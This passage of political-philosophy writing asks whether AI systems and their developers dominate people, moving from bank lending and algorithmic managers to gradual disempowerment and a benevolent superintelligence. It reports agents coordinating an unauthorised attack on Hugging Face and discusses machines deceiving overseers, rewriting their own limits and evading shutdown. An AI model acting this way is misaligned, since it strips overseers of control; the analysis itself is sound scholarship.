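Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the people who develop and deploy an AI system dominate the people it affects. Her argument starts from dependence. If you cannot reach a goal unless I do something, I have power over you, because I can choose whether to let you reach it.

Her example is a bank that uses machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases, to predict how risky it would be to lend to someone. An applicant cannot approve her own loan. She depends on the bank, and the bank relies on the system's prediction. That prediction depends in turn on the managers who commissioned the system, the programmers who wrote it, and whoever decided how many mistakes were acceptable. The argument runs as follows:

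1. People who need a favourable decision from an AI system depend on it to reach their goals.
2. What the system decides depends on those who develop and deploy it.
3. So the developers and deployers have power over the people whom the system judges.
4. Those people have no effective way to hold them to account for this power.
5. Power over people who cannot hold it to account is dominating power.

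Maas supports the fourth step by pointing to how such systems learn. If the bank refused most earlier applicants from one postal code, the system may learn to refuse the next applicant from there, and that refusal may then become further evidence against her neighbours. She may never know that her address counted against her, and the bank may not know either. How badly this affects her freedom depends on whether other banks would lend to her, what she needs the money for, and whether the bank has made anyone answerable for the system's decisions.

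The first three steps show that the bank has power over the applicant, but not that it can interfere with her in Pettit's sense. A bank that refuses a loan normally just declines to add an option. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas 2024) has a better example from public services, in which someone does not get the health care she needs and so cannot find work. If she has a right to that care, a system that wrongly refuses it takes away something that was already hers.

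Maas identifies three sources of this domination. Developers and deployers make the decisions, the technology is hard to understand, and society strengthens the developers while making it harder for everyone else to challenge them. The second source is the most doubtful. If the programmers could not foresee that the system would refuse people from a certain postal code, they did not choose that result, and it is odd to say that they can refuse those people at will. They do choose the data, the acceptable rate of error and whether to release the system, and the bank chooses whether to follow the prediction. Opacity makes it harder to check how programmers and banks use these powers, but it also puts some results beyond anyone's control.

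Maas argues that even if each of the many contributors to a system has only a negligible influence, we should consider their influence together. His argument is reasonable for the bank, which can act on a decision as a group agent. It is less convincing for a larger collection of contributors that includes, say, volunteers who wrote some of the system's free software, because its members cannot decide anything together about the applicant. So it is better to ask which organisations could change her result and know that they could.

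Explaining an AI system's decisions would not be enough to free the person subject to them. Maas compares this to a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They understand him better, but they still cannot make him consider their interests. For the same reason, she doubts that inviting the public to help design AI systems will achieve much if developers can ignore what they hear, so she wants laws that give citizens' participation "teeth".

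### Advertising and social media

Hamilton finds a similar problem in the algorithms that choose advertisements and rank posts. In one of his examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment.

The comparison is weak because nobody at the advertising company wants to spoil his proposal. By Hamilton's own account, accidental interference is not domination. The man can also protect himself with a couple of clicks.

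Hamilton's examples of executives are more persuasive. Mark Zuckerberg rejected proposals that might have limited the spread of inflammatory posts on Facebook, because he feared they would hurt the company's profits. Before an election in Turkey, Elon Musk agreed to the leadership's demands to censor some content on X. Blocking a post takes away the speaker's option of reaching people there, and speech is one of the basic liberties. Hamilton sometimes attributes the power to the algorithms themselves, but in both cases an executive made the decision and could have chosen otherwise, and the people affected had no say.

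It is less clear how much power these companies have over what people believe. An experiment at Facebook found that people who saw more positive posts wrote more positive ones, and likewise for negative posts. But Hamilton accepts that recent research dispels at least some fears about social media, and replies that the potential to influence people is enough for domination. A master who never uses his whip still has the power to use it. But if a company could not change many people's beliefs even when it tried, it would have little unused power of this kind.

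Hamilton also considers the objection that users can leave. He answers that many people need email and online documents for their jobs, and that those who leave still live under the politicians everyone else elects. Some platforms now let users mark posts as "Not Interested", which he counts as a form of power over the algorithm. That power is fragile, because the company can normally remove the button.

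### Three versions of the algorithmic manager

Some warehouses use what the economist Yanis Varoufakis calls "algo-bosses". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these algorithms assign work and cut the hours of, or even dismiss, workers who fall below standards the algorithms themselves generate. The workers typically cannot contest the results. The entry suggests that they may have a master even though no agent is that master.

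Whether that is right depends on what the company can still do. The table compares three versions of Ruth's case that differ only in this respect. The answers are inferences from Pettit's definition, and neither he nor the encyclopedia entry discusses these versions.

| Can the company redirect the AI manager? | Who dominates Ruth if the AI manager is an agent? | Who dominates her if it is only a tool? |
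|---|---|---|
| Yes, at once | The company, and the AI manager too if it can act before anyone stops it | The company |
| Yes, but it never does | The company and the AI manager | The company |
| No longer | The AI manager | Nobody at the warehouse |

In the first version, head office can rewrite the AI manager's instructions, reverse a dismissal or switch the system off within minutes. This does not help Ruth, because the control belongs to the company and not to her. The AI manager is like a human manager who can dismiss her on his own initiative. If a person at head office must approve every dismissal, the AI manager only advises. But if that person approves hundreds of dismissals a day without reading them, the AI manager still decides whether Ruth keeps her job.

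The developer might also dominate Ruth. It could issue an update that made every AI manager it supplies stricter about rest breaks. If it knows it can do this, and its customers have no practical way to refuse the update, it has power over her working day without having heard of her.

In the second version, the company could do all these things but has never looked at a dismissal. Ruth might reasonably feel that she works for the machine. She is like a slave whose owner lives abroad and leaves everything to an overseer. The overseer may be the only person the slave has to please, though the owner could still sell the slave by letter. On Pettit's view, a power-holder's own restraint removes its power only if the restraint is disabling, as a deep-seated neurosis can be. Mere lack of interest in its packers does not disable the company, so it still has power over them.

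The answer changes if nobody at the company knows that it can overrule the system. Perhaps the only engineer who understood the controls has retired, and no one has read the instructions since. A dominator must be aware of its power, so the company does not dominate Ruth through the system until someone there reads them. This result is awkward because it seems to reward companies for not paying attention, but the company is still to blame for putting Ruth under a system that it did not bother to understand.

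The third version could come about gradually. The company dismisses the people who knew how to run the warehouse by hand, and its suppliers and drivers come to deal only with the AI manager. At some point, switching off the AI manager would bankrupt the company. The company could still switch it off, and might do so if its directors were angry enough. The third version begins only when no decision by the company would have any effect.

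If the AI manager is an agent, it is the only agent at the warehouse with power over Ruth's job. If it is a tool, her situation resembles Blunt's case of machines that keep enforcing a dead legislator's rules. Hasan could say that a structure dominates her. Pettit would have to look for a dominating agent outside the warehouse, perhaps a state that could order it to close, or else say that she suffers a grave misfortune that people caused and nobody now controls.

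A law against unfair dismissal can protect Ruth in the first two versions, because the company can obey it. In the third, the company could not give her the job back even if a court ruled in her favour. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to require companies to remain able to overrule their systems. That requirement would ensure that the company could obey the law, but it would not free Ruth by itself, because she would still be under the company's power.

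### When nobody is fully responsible

Now suppose the AI manager dismisses Ruth because it has confused her with another packer. The developer tested the system carefully, the company monitored it, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the mistake. List calls this a responsibility gap. On his definition, adapted from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, there is a gap when something that can act but cannot bear responsibility causes a harm, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been.

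List thinks people are responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Something can still go wrong even when they do all this with proper care, but he does not think a system's unpredictability alone excuses anyone. That seems right, because a company that lets an unpredictable system dismiss people has chosen to expose them to its mistakes.

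*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the problem is not special to AI and reduces either to the "problem of many hands", in which responsibility is spread thinly over many contributors, or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible. The first description suits a case in which the developer, the installer and the warehouse each made a small error. It suits Ruth's case less well, because nobody involved did anything wrong.

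List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or their legal representatives take full responsibility for them. The representatives might need to hold assets or insurance to cover fines and compensation. If nobody can build a system fit to bear responsibility but society still wants to use autonomous AI, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator must pay for any harm the system causes, even without being at fault. Food producers already face similar rules. List's aim is to stop people from escaping liability by saying that "the algorithm did it".

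*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply by Michael Da Silva, objects to both parts of the proposal. A system that diagnoses illness more accurately than doctors could save many lives even if it could not make moral judgments, and regulators could still test it and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. More people would die if its use were delayed until a morally responsible version existed.

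Da Silva objects that transferring liability burdens people who, by List's own description, are not fully responsible. The responsibility gap exists because nobody deserves all the blame, so the law would have to pick someone and treat them as fully to blame. Company law can do this more fairly, because directors belong to the company and have agreed to answer for it. A programmer has no such relation to a medical system that keeps changing after it is sold, and the hospital that bought it may be unable to follow every change. Da Silva thinks the only plausible version of the proposal would make companies liable for their products under the ordinary rules for companies. For medical AI, he suggests a no-fault insurance scheme that pays injured patients without holding anyone liable.

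He is right that ruining a careful programmer would be unfair. But holding someone strictly liable need not mean blaming them. The warehouse company chose to use the AI manager and profits from it, so making the company pay for the manager's mistakes treats those mistakes as an expense of doing business. Da Silva could answer that this is merely corporate liability, but Ruth would have no reason to mind that as long as somebody paid.

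### Is a gap in responsibility also a gap in domination?

Responsibility usually concerns something that has happened, while domination concerns what someone is able to do. Before the AI manager confused Ruth with another packer, her employer could already use it to dismiss her at will. The employer dominated her then, and still does even if nobody is fully responsible for the mistake. If the AI manager is an agent, it too can dominate her without being responsible for what it does, as the seven-year-old king can.

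Closing a responsibility gap does not necessarily end domination either. A company might accept full liability for its AI manager and pay every packer the system wrongly dismissed. If it remained free to dismiss anyone it disliked, Ruth would still need its permission to keep her job.

Strict liability can work as an external check on power because it makes harmful decisions expensive for the company that controls the AI system. Da Silva's no-fault scheme compensates people but gives that company less reason to be careful, unless its contributions rise with the number of claims. Neither List nor Da Silva discusses this difference. Da Silva's scheme may be fairer if the only aim is to help people after an accident, but limiting power also requires that someone who can change the system lose something when it does harm.

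There would be a gap in domination only if nobody held the power. The third version of Ruth's case is the clearest candidate, but only if the AI manager is a tool. Even then, there may be no gap in responsibility, because the directors may have known what they were doing when they gave up control of the system.

### Many copies of one model

So far Ruth has faced one AI manager, but a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model. Suppose every large warehouse in her region uses a copy to hire packers. One copy rejects her because of a long gap in her work history, and the others reject her for the same reason.

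Being identical does not make these copies a group agent. Unlike Pettit's strangers on the beach, they do not even act together. Each assesses Ruth's application separately, and no common procedure produces a shared judgment of her. They would come closer to being a group agent if they shared records, combined their judgments by settled rules and acted on the result.

Copies of one AI model might find it easier than human strangers to become a latent team. A copy that knew about the others could use its own inclinations to guess which plan they would choose. But it could guess wrongly, since separate runs of the same model can judge the same case differently.

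The copies fit Jaarte's idea of a diffuse collective better as long as they don't communicate or think about one another. They share a tendency to turn Ruth down, people can identify them as the region's hiring systems, and she has no comparable power over them. Together they may leave her without work, which no single copy could do.

The developer may be able to change all the copies with one update, whereas nobody can change what Jaarte's hundreds of investors want by editing a file. If the developer knows that the copies are turning away people like Ruth and can change this at will, she faces a single dominator after all. If each warehouse has its own version that the developer can no longer update, the only possible dominator is the diffuse collective.

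Copies can also begin to act together without permission. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Redwood Research, which had a staff member working on the investigation, reports that a second model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and that OpenAI has since described agents using such boards in training from May.

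The message board let the agents propose a plan and find out who would join, which the strangers in the park had no way to do. During those days the agents were at least a team, and if they could have acted together against other targets as soon as they wanted to, they had the kind of power that Lovett and Pettit attribute to capable teams. It is less certain that they were a group agent, because that depends on whether they had a settled way of making common decisions, which they could have used to decide what to do when their first plan failed.

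OpenAI had not authorised the attack, so the agents were not simply carrying out its will. But OpenAI ran them and could shut them down, so their power depended partly on its failure to notice or stop them. The ability to shut a system down is a weak check while nobody knows there is a reason to use it. On List's account, OpenAI may also be responsible for designing the agents and authorising their use, even though it did not choose the target.

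### Gradual disempowerment

AI systems might also change who has power without conspiring or disobeying anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people's interests fairly well mainly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice let people steer these systems deliberately, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work has mattered at least as much.

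If AI systems do most of this work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed to do it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. People as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

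Kulveit and colleagues do not describe people's loss of influence in their scenario as domination, and having no influence is different from having a master. A slave may influence a kind master a great deal by flattery and still be under his power. Someone alone on an island influences nobody but is under nobody's power. Whether their scenario involves domination depends on who could interfere with people once they had lost their influence.

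The facilitation view can explain much of it as a change in the economy that gives a group agent, the state, its dominating power. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could do the same. It could also use automated police and soldiers that would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Republicans think citizens control their government partly because they can resist it, so a government that no longer had to fear resistance would dominate them even if it still held elections.

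If people lose their wages, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could make this worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Even if the government kept everyone comfortable for generations, it would still have the power to stop paying its critics. An income would protect people from private employers, but they would also need a way to stop the government from taking it away.

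Part of the scenario fits Roberts's view of the market better. Competition might force directors to hand their decisions to machines. If the economy then turned towards building computers for purposes that no human cared about, people would be subject to a process that nobody directed. Roberts would call this domination, and Cordelli would probably call it alienation. On Pettit's view, it would become domination only if some agent, perhaps an AI system that controlled the land or the electricity, gained the power to interfere with people at will.

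The need for human labour may explain why many states came to educate their citizens and keep them healthy, but on the republican view it was never enough to make anyone free. Slave-owners depended completely on their slaves' labour, but this did not make the slaves any freer. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work without suffering too badly, as workers with a union and some savings can.

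Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe how one loss of influence leads to another but, in Jedlička's view, neglect the reactions that might slow or reverse the process. People act on what they expect. Customers who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect machines to replace them might organise long before it happens. Jedlička also borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people may decide not to walk through.

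Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that automated security forces could make protest ineffective. This is a reasonable answer about the later stages, because most successful resistance in history took place when rulers still needed human workers and soldiers. Jedlička's objection is stronger for the early stages, when people could still strike, vote and refuse to serve. As long as these actions are effective, people keep some control over the state and their employers, and the prospect of losing that control gives them a reason to use it.

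## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would dominate

In the gradual disempowerment scenario, people lose their influence even though no machine tries to rule them. Suppose instead that one AI system gained power over everyone and was kind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field of interest. Some researchers fear that one could arrive suddenly, because an AI slightly cleverer than its makers might build another slightly cleverer than itself, and so on. Many of them therefore worry about the "Friendly AI problem" of how to make sure such a system would keep caring about humans. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that people would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and that "if we're lucky" the machines might keep us as pets.

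### Sparrow's argument about pets

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a superintelligence that cared about people would enslave them. People could do as they pleased only for as long as the machine allowed it, like a dog whose kind owner gives it the run of the house. Sparrow expects they would pander to the machine, as cats and dogs work to please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

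Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument in numbered steps. In a slightly condensed form, it runs as follows:

1. Freedom is something people should want.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to have no dominator.
3. Anyone who should want to have no dominator should want nothing to exist that has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have such power.
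5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck compares the decision to build a superintelligence to boarding a plane. Most people accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was to survive a hijacking, they would not board, whatever the odds. Sparrow thinks AI research is like the second flight, because even its best outcome is bad. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should "think again about the wisdom of researching AI at all".

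The fourth step assumes that superior intelligence brings power. According to Sparrow, this is "an article of faith" among writers on superintelligence, who expect such a machine to outwit any attempt to restrain it. A republican need not accept the assumption. Pettit distinguishes having a power from possibly acquiring one, so a superintelligence with no means of affecting anything outside a sealed laboratory would not yet dominate anyone. But if it could persuade people to release it whenever it liked, it would already have the power. Sparrow can fairly use the assumption against people who work on the Friendly AI problem, since they worry about the machine's motives only because they think nobody could stop it.

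### Could its kindness make it safe?

A defender of friendly AI might say that it would interfere only in people's interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The machine would also be acting on its own view of those interests. Luck quotes Pettit's remark that someone who helps you according to his own interpretation of your interests, and treats your own interpretation as inferior, acts on his will, not yours. For example, a superintelligence might ban motorcycles because it knew that riders underestimated the danger, but the riders would still have lost control of the choice.

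Sparrow sees some merit in having the machine consult people and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service does for a government, but he thinks free people need their rulers to be "hostage to reason". Rulers must listen to reasons, and people must be able to stop them when the reasons they give are unconvincing, as citizens can in the last resort by overthrowing a government. A superintelligence that asked everyone's opinion and always followed it would still dominate people if it could ignore them whenever it liked.

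The most ambitious proposal is to build a machine that could never want to harm people. Sparrow says this pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. If the machine could want to harm people but never will, they are still in its power, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks they would be free only if its design made such a desire impossible.

Pettit's view of internal limits explains why the difference matters. He wrote in 2012 that only external checks can contain domination, but Simpson notes that in a 2008 essay Pettit also accepted an internal check if it is disabling, "as a phobia is". Someone with a severe phobia of blood could not stab a neighbour even in a rage, whereas a pacifist could, and could also give up pacifism.

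It is unclear whether the values that developers train into an AI system are more like the phobia or the pacifism. The fact that the system did not choose them does not settle the question, because people usually learn convictions from an upbringing they did not choose. A better test is whether the values would hold, as a phobia would, when the system's other goals and its surroundings pushed against them. The values of today's systems do not reliably hold. Menon and colleagues found that several models picked up the mistakes of a predecessor that had strayed from its instructions, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission. On this evidence, trained-in values are closer to convictions, and a superintelligence that had only such values would be a kind master.

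Better training might produce firmer values, but a superintelligence might also be able to alter itself, much as a person can go to a therapist to overcome a phobia. To avoid dominating people, it would therefore have to be unable to want to remove its own limits, as well as unable to want to harm people. And if its developer could retrain it, people would depend on the developer's good will, however firmly the machine held its values.

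Even a perfectly secure limit that stopped a machine from acting against people's interests might let it overrule them for their own good. Similarly, a surgeon who was psychologically unable to harm a patient could still operate without the patient's consent if she was sure the operation would help. Sparrow's reply about the benevolent dictator implies that overruling people in this way would be domination. In a passage he quotes, Pettit requires power to track people's interests "according to their own judgements". To free people, a limit would have to make the machine unable to interfere without their permission.

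That limit would also reduce a danger that Sparrow mentions. If developers permanently fixed a machine's idea of human interests, that idea might come to differ from what people wanted. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to produce paperclips uses human beings as raw material. A machine that needed permission would have to stop when people saw what it was doing and objected, unless it could deceive them into agreeing.

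Sparrow doubts that a machine with built-in limits on its desires would still be an agent, and therefore that it would be "genuinely" intelligent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. He allows that being incapable of many more desires might make a difference. List's conditions for agency support Luck, because a system that cannot want certain things can still pursue other goals. If Sparrow were right, his case against friendly AI would be weaker, because on Pettit's theory a machine that was not an agent could not dominate anyone, and people would need protection only from whoever controlled it.

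### Should we also want God not to exist?

Luck points out that Sparrow's argument also seems to apply to God. If we should not want anything to have uncontrolled power over us, we should not want God to exist, whether or not we believe God does. Luck calls someone who draws this conclusion an anti-theist, and someone who wants God to exist a pro-theist. He hopes that pro-theists who find Sparrow's argument persuasive will reconsider its premises.

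Luck bases the comparison on the philosopher Richard Swinburne's abstract conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and no irrational influence could stop it from taking that action. The God of the Old Testament does not suit the comparison, because he clearly interferes with people who have no control over him, for example by having a part in the death of Job's children. Luck needs only a God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the machine. This God might never intervene in the world, as long as he was able to.

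Luck then looks for a difference between God and a superintelligence that would exempt God from Sparrow's argument. God's goodness is not such a difference, since Sparrow has already rejected benevolence as a protection. God might consult people before doing anything that affected them, but nobody could remove God from power if they disagreed. God cannot have immoral or irrational desires, yet believers do not usually conclude from this that God is not an agent. Nobody could pass the eyeball test with God. Luck concludes that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God at least as well as to a superintelligence.

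Luck gives too little weight to a difference between God's goodness and a machine's. Pettit distrusts a master's principles because the master may be weak or malicious. Swinburne's God can be neither, so God's goodness would prevent God from doing wrong more completely than any phobia could, while a machine's goodness would depend on whether its engineers had succeeded. But God would still dominate people unless God were also unable to override their choices, because a being that can only do good may still do it without asking. Some believers hold that God gave people free will, but Luck notes that free will is not enough for control in Pettit's sense, since a slave has free will too.

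Republicans who do not mind being anti-theists can accept the conclusion, so the parallel does not refute Sparrow. It has more force against someone who admires Pettit's theory and also hopes there is a God. That person must value something more than non-domination, and should ask whether a superintelligence could provide it.

Luck adds a non-religious case. Somewhere in the galaxy there may be a civilisation so advanced that it could interfere with human beings at any time, and so benevolent that it would do so only when this was right. He thinks it would be suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. This seems correct, but the mistake is in the third premise, not in valuing freedom. People can object to the aliens' power over them without wishing that the aliens didn't exist. Republicans who opposed slavery wanted to end the masters' power, but they didn't have to want the masters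 dead. Sparrow's conclusion about superintelligence follows only if nobody could build one without giving it power over everyone.

### Pettit on machine-like creatures

Luck also finds a hint in Pettit's work that machines might be good for freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), after proposing measures against domination by private parties and by the state, Pettit admitted that they might be an unattainable wish-list. He wrote that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he had described. Luck takes this to suggest that incorruptible and highly intelligent beings would be better than humans at establishing a free state, though he grants that the remark may be only a rhetorical device.

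Pettit's remark supports a weaker claim than Luck needs. The creatures he describes would *sustain* a republic, and they could do that as honest officials and vigilant citizens under one another's control. Pettit does not suggest that they should rule over human beings who cannot check them. At most, his remark supports giving some public work to machines that do not take bribes or hold grudges, as long as citizens can overrule them. A single superintelligence with power over everyone would be more like the good king who still dominates his subjects.

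### Luck's case for accepting a master

In the end, Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this must be bad. He describes two futures. In both, humanity uses a superintelligence to transform itself and becomes decadent and fearful, despite the machine's efforts. To protect its luxuries, humanity decides to attack every civilisation that has, or might soon build, a superintelligence. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against those interests and stops the attack.

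Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though people in it have a master. He therefore replaces the first premise with the claim that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us "for the right reasons". He calls this optimal freedom. The ideal dominator would leave people as free as possible and interfere only when the good it did outweighed the loss of freedom. For example, it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

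The story of the two futures shows that someone should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, which is a weaker conclusion than Luck's. Police officers who stop a murderer also act against his will, but on Pettit's theory they do not dominate him if he and his fellow citizens share equal control over the police. A machine that could only disable weapons aimed at other civilisations would also have prevented the war, without having power over anyone's marriage or job.

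The story is still awkward for republicans, because the wrongdoer is humanity as a whole. A machine under human control would presumably have obeyed the order to attack. A republican could say that the threatened civilisations should share control of the machine. This fits the theory, since they are among those its power affects, but it is little help to a civilisation that has never heard of human beings.

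Luck also appeals to parenthood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She wants the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" that still provides both. Luck concludes from this that domination is sometimes permissible. He does not claim that adults are as vulnerable as children, though he notes that someone could argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

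Parents' power differs from a superintelligence's in ways that matter to a republican, because courts can take a child away from cruel parents and most children grow up and leave. If Gheaus's standard applied to superintelligence, people would have to look for the least dominating way to get its benefits, which might be several narrower systems that they could switch off.

The phrase "for the right reasons" causes a further difficulty. Luck means reasons that are right, not merely ones the dominator believes are right, and people under a superintelligence might be unable to tell the difference. If it banned a political party and said that this would prevent a war, they would have to take its word for it. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

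His disagreement with Sparrow is therefore smaller than it looks. Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but insists that they would be giving up their freedom and that the benefits would have to be spectacular. If the alternative were extinction, many republicans would probably agree. Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook the loss of freedom because they think of freedom as non-interference, and because some of their funding comes from people and organisations that already have great power over others. These reasons may explain the oversight, but they do not help us decide how much freedom is worth giving up.

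### What people would have to keep

Neither Sparrow nor Luck says much about whether people could keep control of a superintelligence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines an arrangement that should make keeping control as easy as possible. In it, a single AI system, far more capable than any human institution, has one limited job, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and they must renew its authority at regular intervals. The system also does its best to do that job.

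Rost argues that people would still be under a benevolent superintelligence's power, because a legal right to override the system is worthless if nobody can use it. Central banks also have independent power, and their staff understand monetary policy better than most legislators. But legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's officials, replace them and change the bank's mandate. With a superintelligence, the people in charge might not be able to do any of this effectively. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, and Rost says this "loses its target" when the power comes from the gap in ability itself.

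A gap in ability does not always bring domination. No citizen could defeat an army, but citizens can be free if they control it together. Whether a superintelligence dominates people depends on whether they could make it stop, with the help of any tools and institutions they control. Hamilton mentions Pettit's early word for what they would need, "antipower", a reciprocal power over whoever governs their lives. In practice, this would have to include the power to refuse the system's decisions, contest them and shut it down.

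People can refuse only if they can say no without suffering too badly and the system cannot go ahead anyway. They could lose this power without anyone taking it from them. Rost describes three ways the system's limited job might grow. Legislatures might give the system more work because it had done the first job so well. It might go beyond its mandate in an emergency, and people might approve afterwards because it had succeeded. Or problems might overlap so much that nobody could say where its job ended. Even if elected governments authorised every step of the first way, someone who rejected the system's decisions would have nowhere else to go if it ended up running the hospitals and the electricity supply.

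Contesting a decision is harder, because people need to judge whether it was a good one. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden because researchers lack the tools to read it from reasoning that no human could follow. A diligent citizen can get through a judge's 200-page opinion, but if no human could follow the machine's reasons, nobody could tell whether it had treated them fairly. Rost thinks republicans need new theory for this case, because Pettit's assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

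This may overstate the problem, since people can control a power without understanding how its holder thinks. A patient can refuse an operation even if she cannot follow the surgeon's explanation. The drinker who gave away the key to his alcohol cabinet need not understand his friend's reasons, as long as she has to return the key on his terms. People could therefore retain a veto over a superintelligence even if they were poor judges of its proposals. The more serious danger is that it would mislead them into giving permission. Such deception would itself be interference, and people might never discover it if they could not check what the machine told them. They would need a source of information that the machine did not control. Rost mentions research in which weaker supervisors partly oversee stronger AI models, but partial oversight may not be enough against a machine that is trying to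 deceive.

The power to shut the system down depends on what AI researchers call corrigibility. A corrigible system cooperates when people correct it or switch it off, even if it has an incentive to resist. Rost considers four ways a superintelligence might become corrigible, and republicans should not regard them as equally good. The table applies Pettit's standard for checks on power to each of them, which Rost does not do in this way.

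| Why the machine accepts shutdown | Do people control its power? |
|---|---|
| It values accepting human correction | No, unless the value disables it as a phobia would |
| It reasons that accepting correction keeps people's trust | No; it may resist once it no longer needs their trust |
| Its design makes the switch impossible to get round | Yes, if people can use the switch |
| It lacks the ability to get round the switch | Yes, for as long as it lacks the ability |

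Rost says that nobody has demonstrated a design of the third kind for a system this capable, and that the fourth case contradicts the assumption that the machine is superintelligent. The second claim needs more argument, because a machine might surpass human beings at nearly every intellectual task and still have no access to networks, weapons or factories. Whether it could persuade someone to help it gain that access depends on the people and security around it as well as on its intelligence. If it could not, people might enjoy some of its benefits without having a master.

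Rost also suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals might check one another. These external checks would be an improvement on a single ruler, but Simpson's slave with three masters was hardly free, although no master could act alone. If the systems could easily agree on a common plan, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board, people would be under their joint power. The arrangement would protect people only if they controlled at least some of the systems and those systems were strong enough to stop the rest.

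Rost argues that with a superintelligence these protections would tend to fail together, because each relies on people's ability to judge what the machine is doing. For instance, a shutdown switch is of little use to people who don't know there is a reason to press it. A central bank, by contrast, can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators who can replace its governor, so one check makes up for the weakness of another.

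It also matters who controls the off switch. If a single company or government did, everyone else would have exchanged one master for another. On Pettit's theory, people would need an equal share in deciding when to use it, through institutions they could trust not to ignore them. They would also have to be able to live without the machine, at least for a time. If switching it off meant running out of food within a week, the machine would know that they would hardly ever dare to do it.
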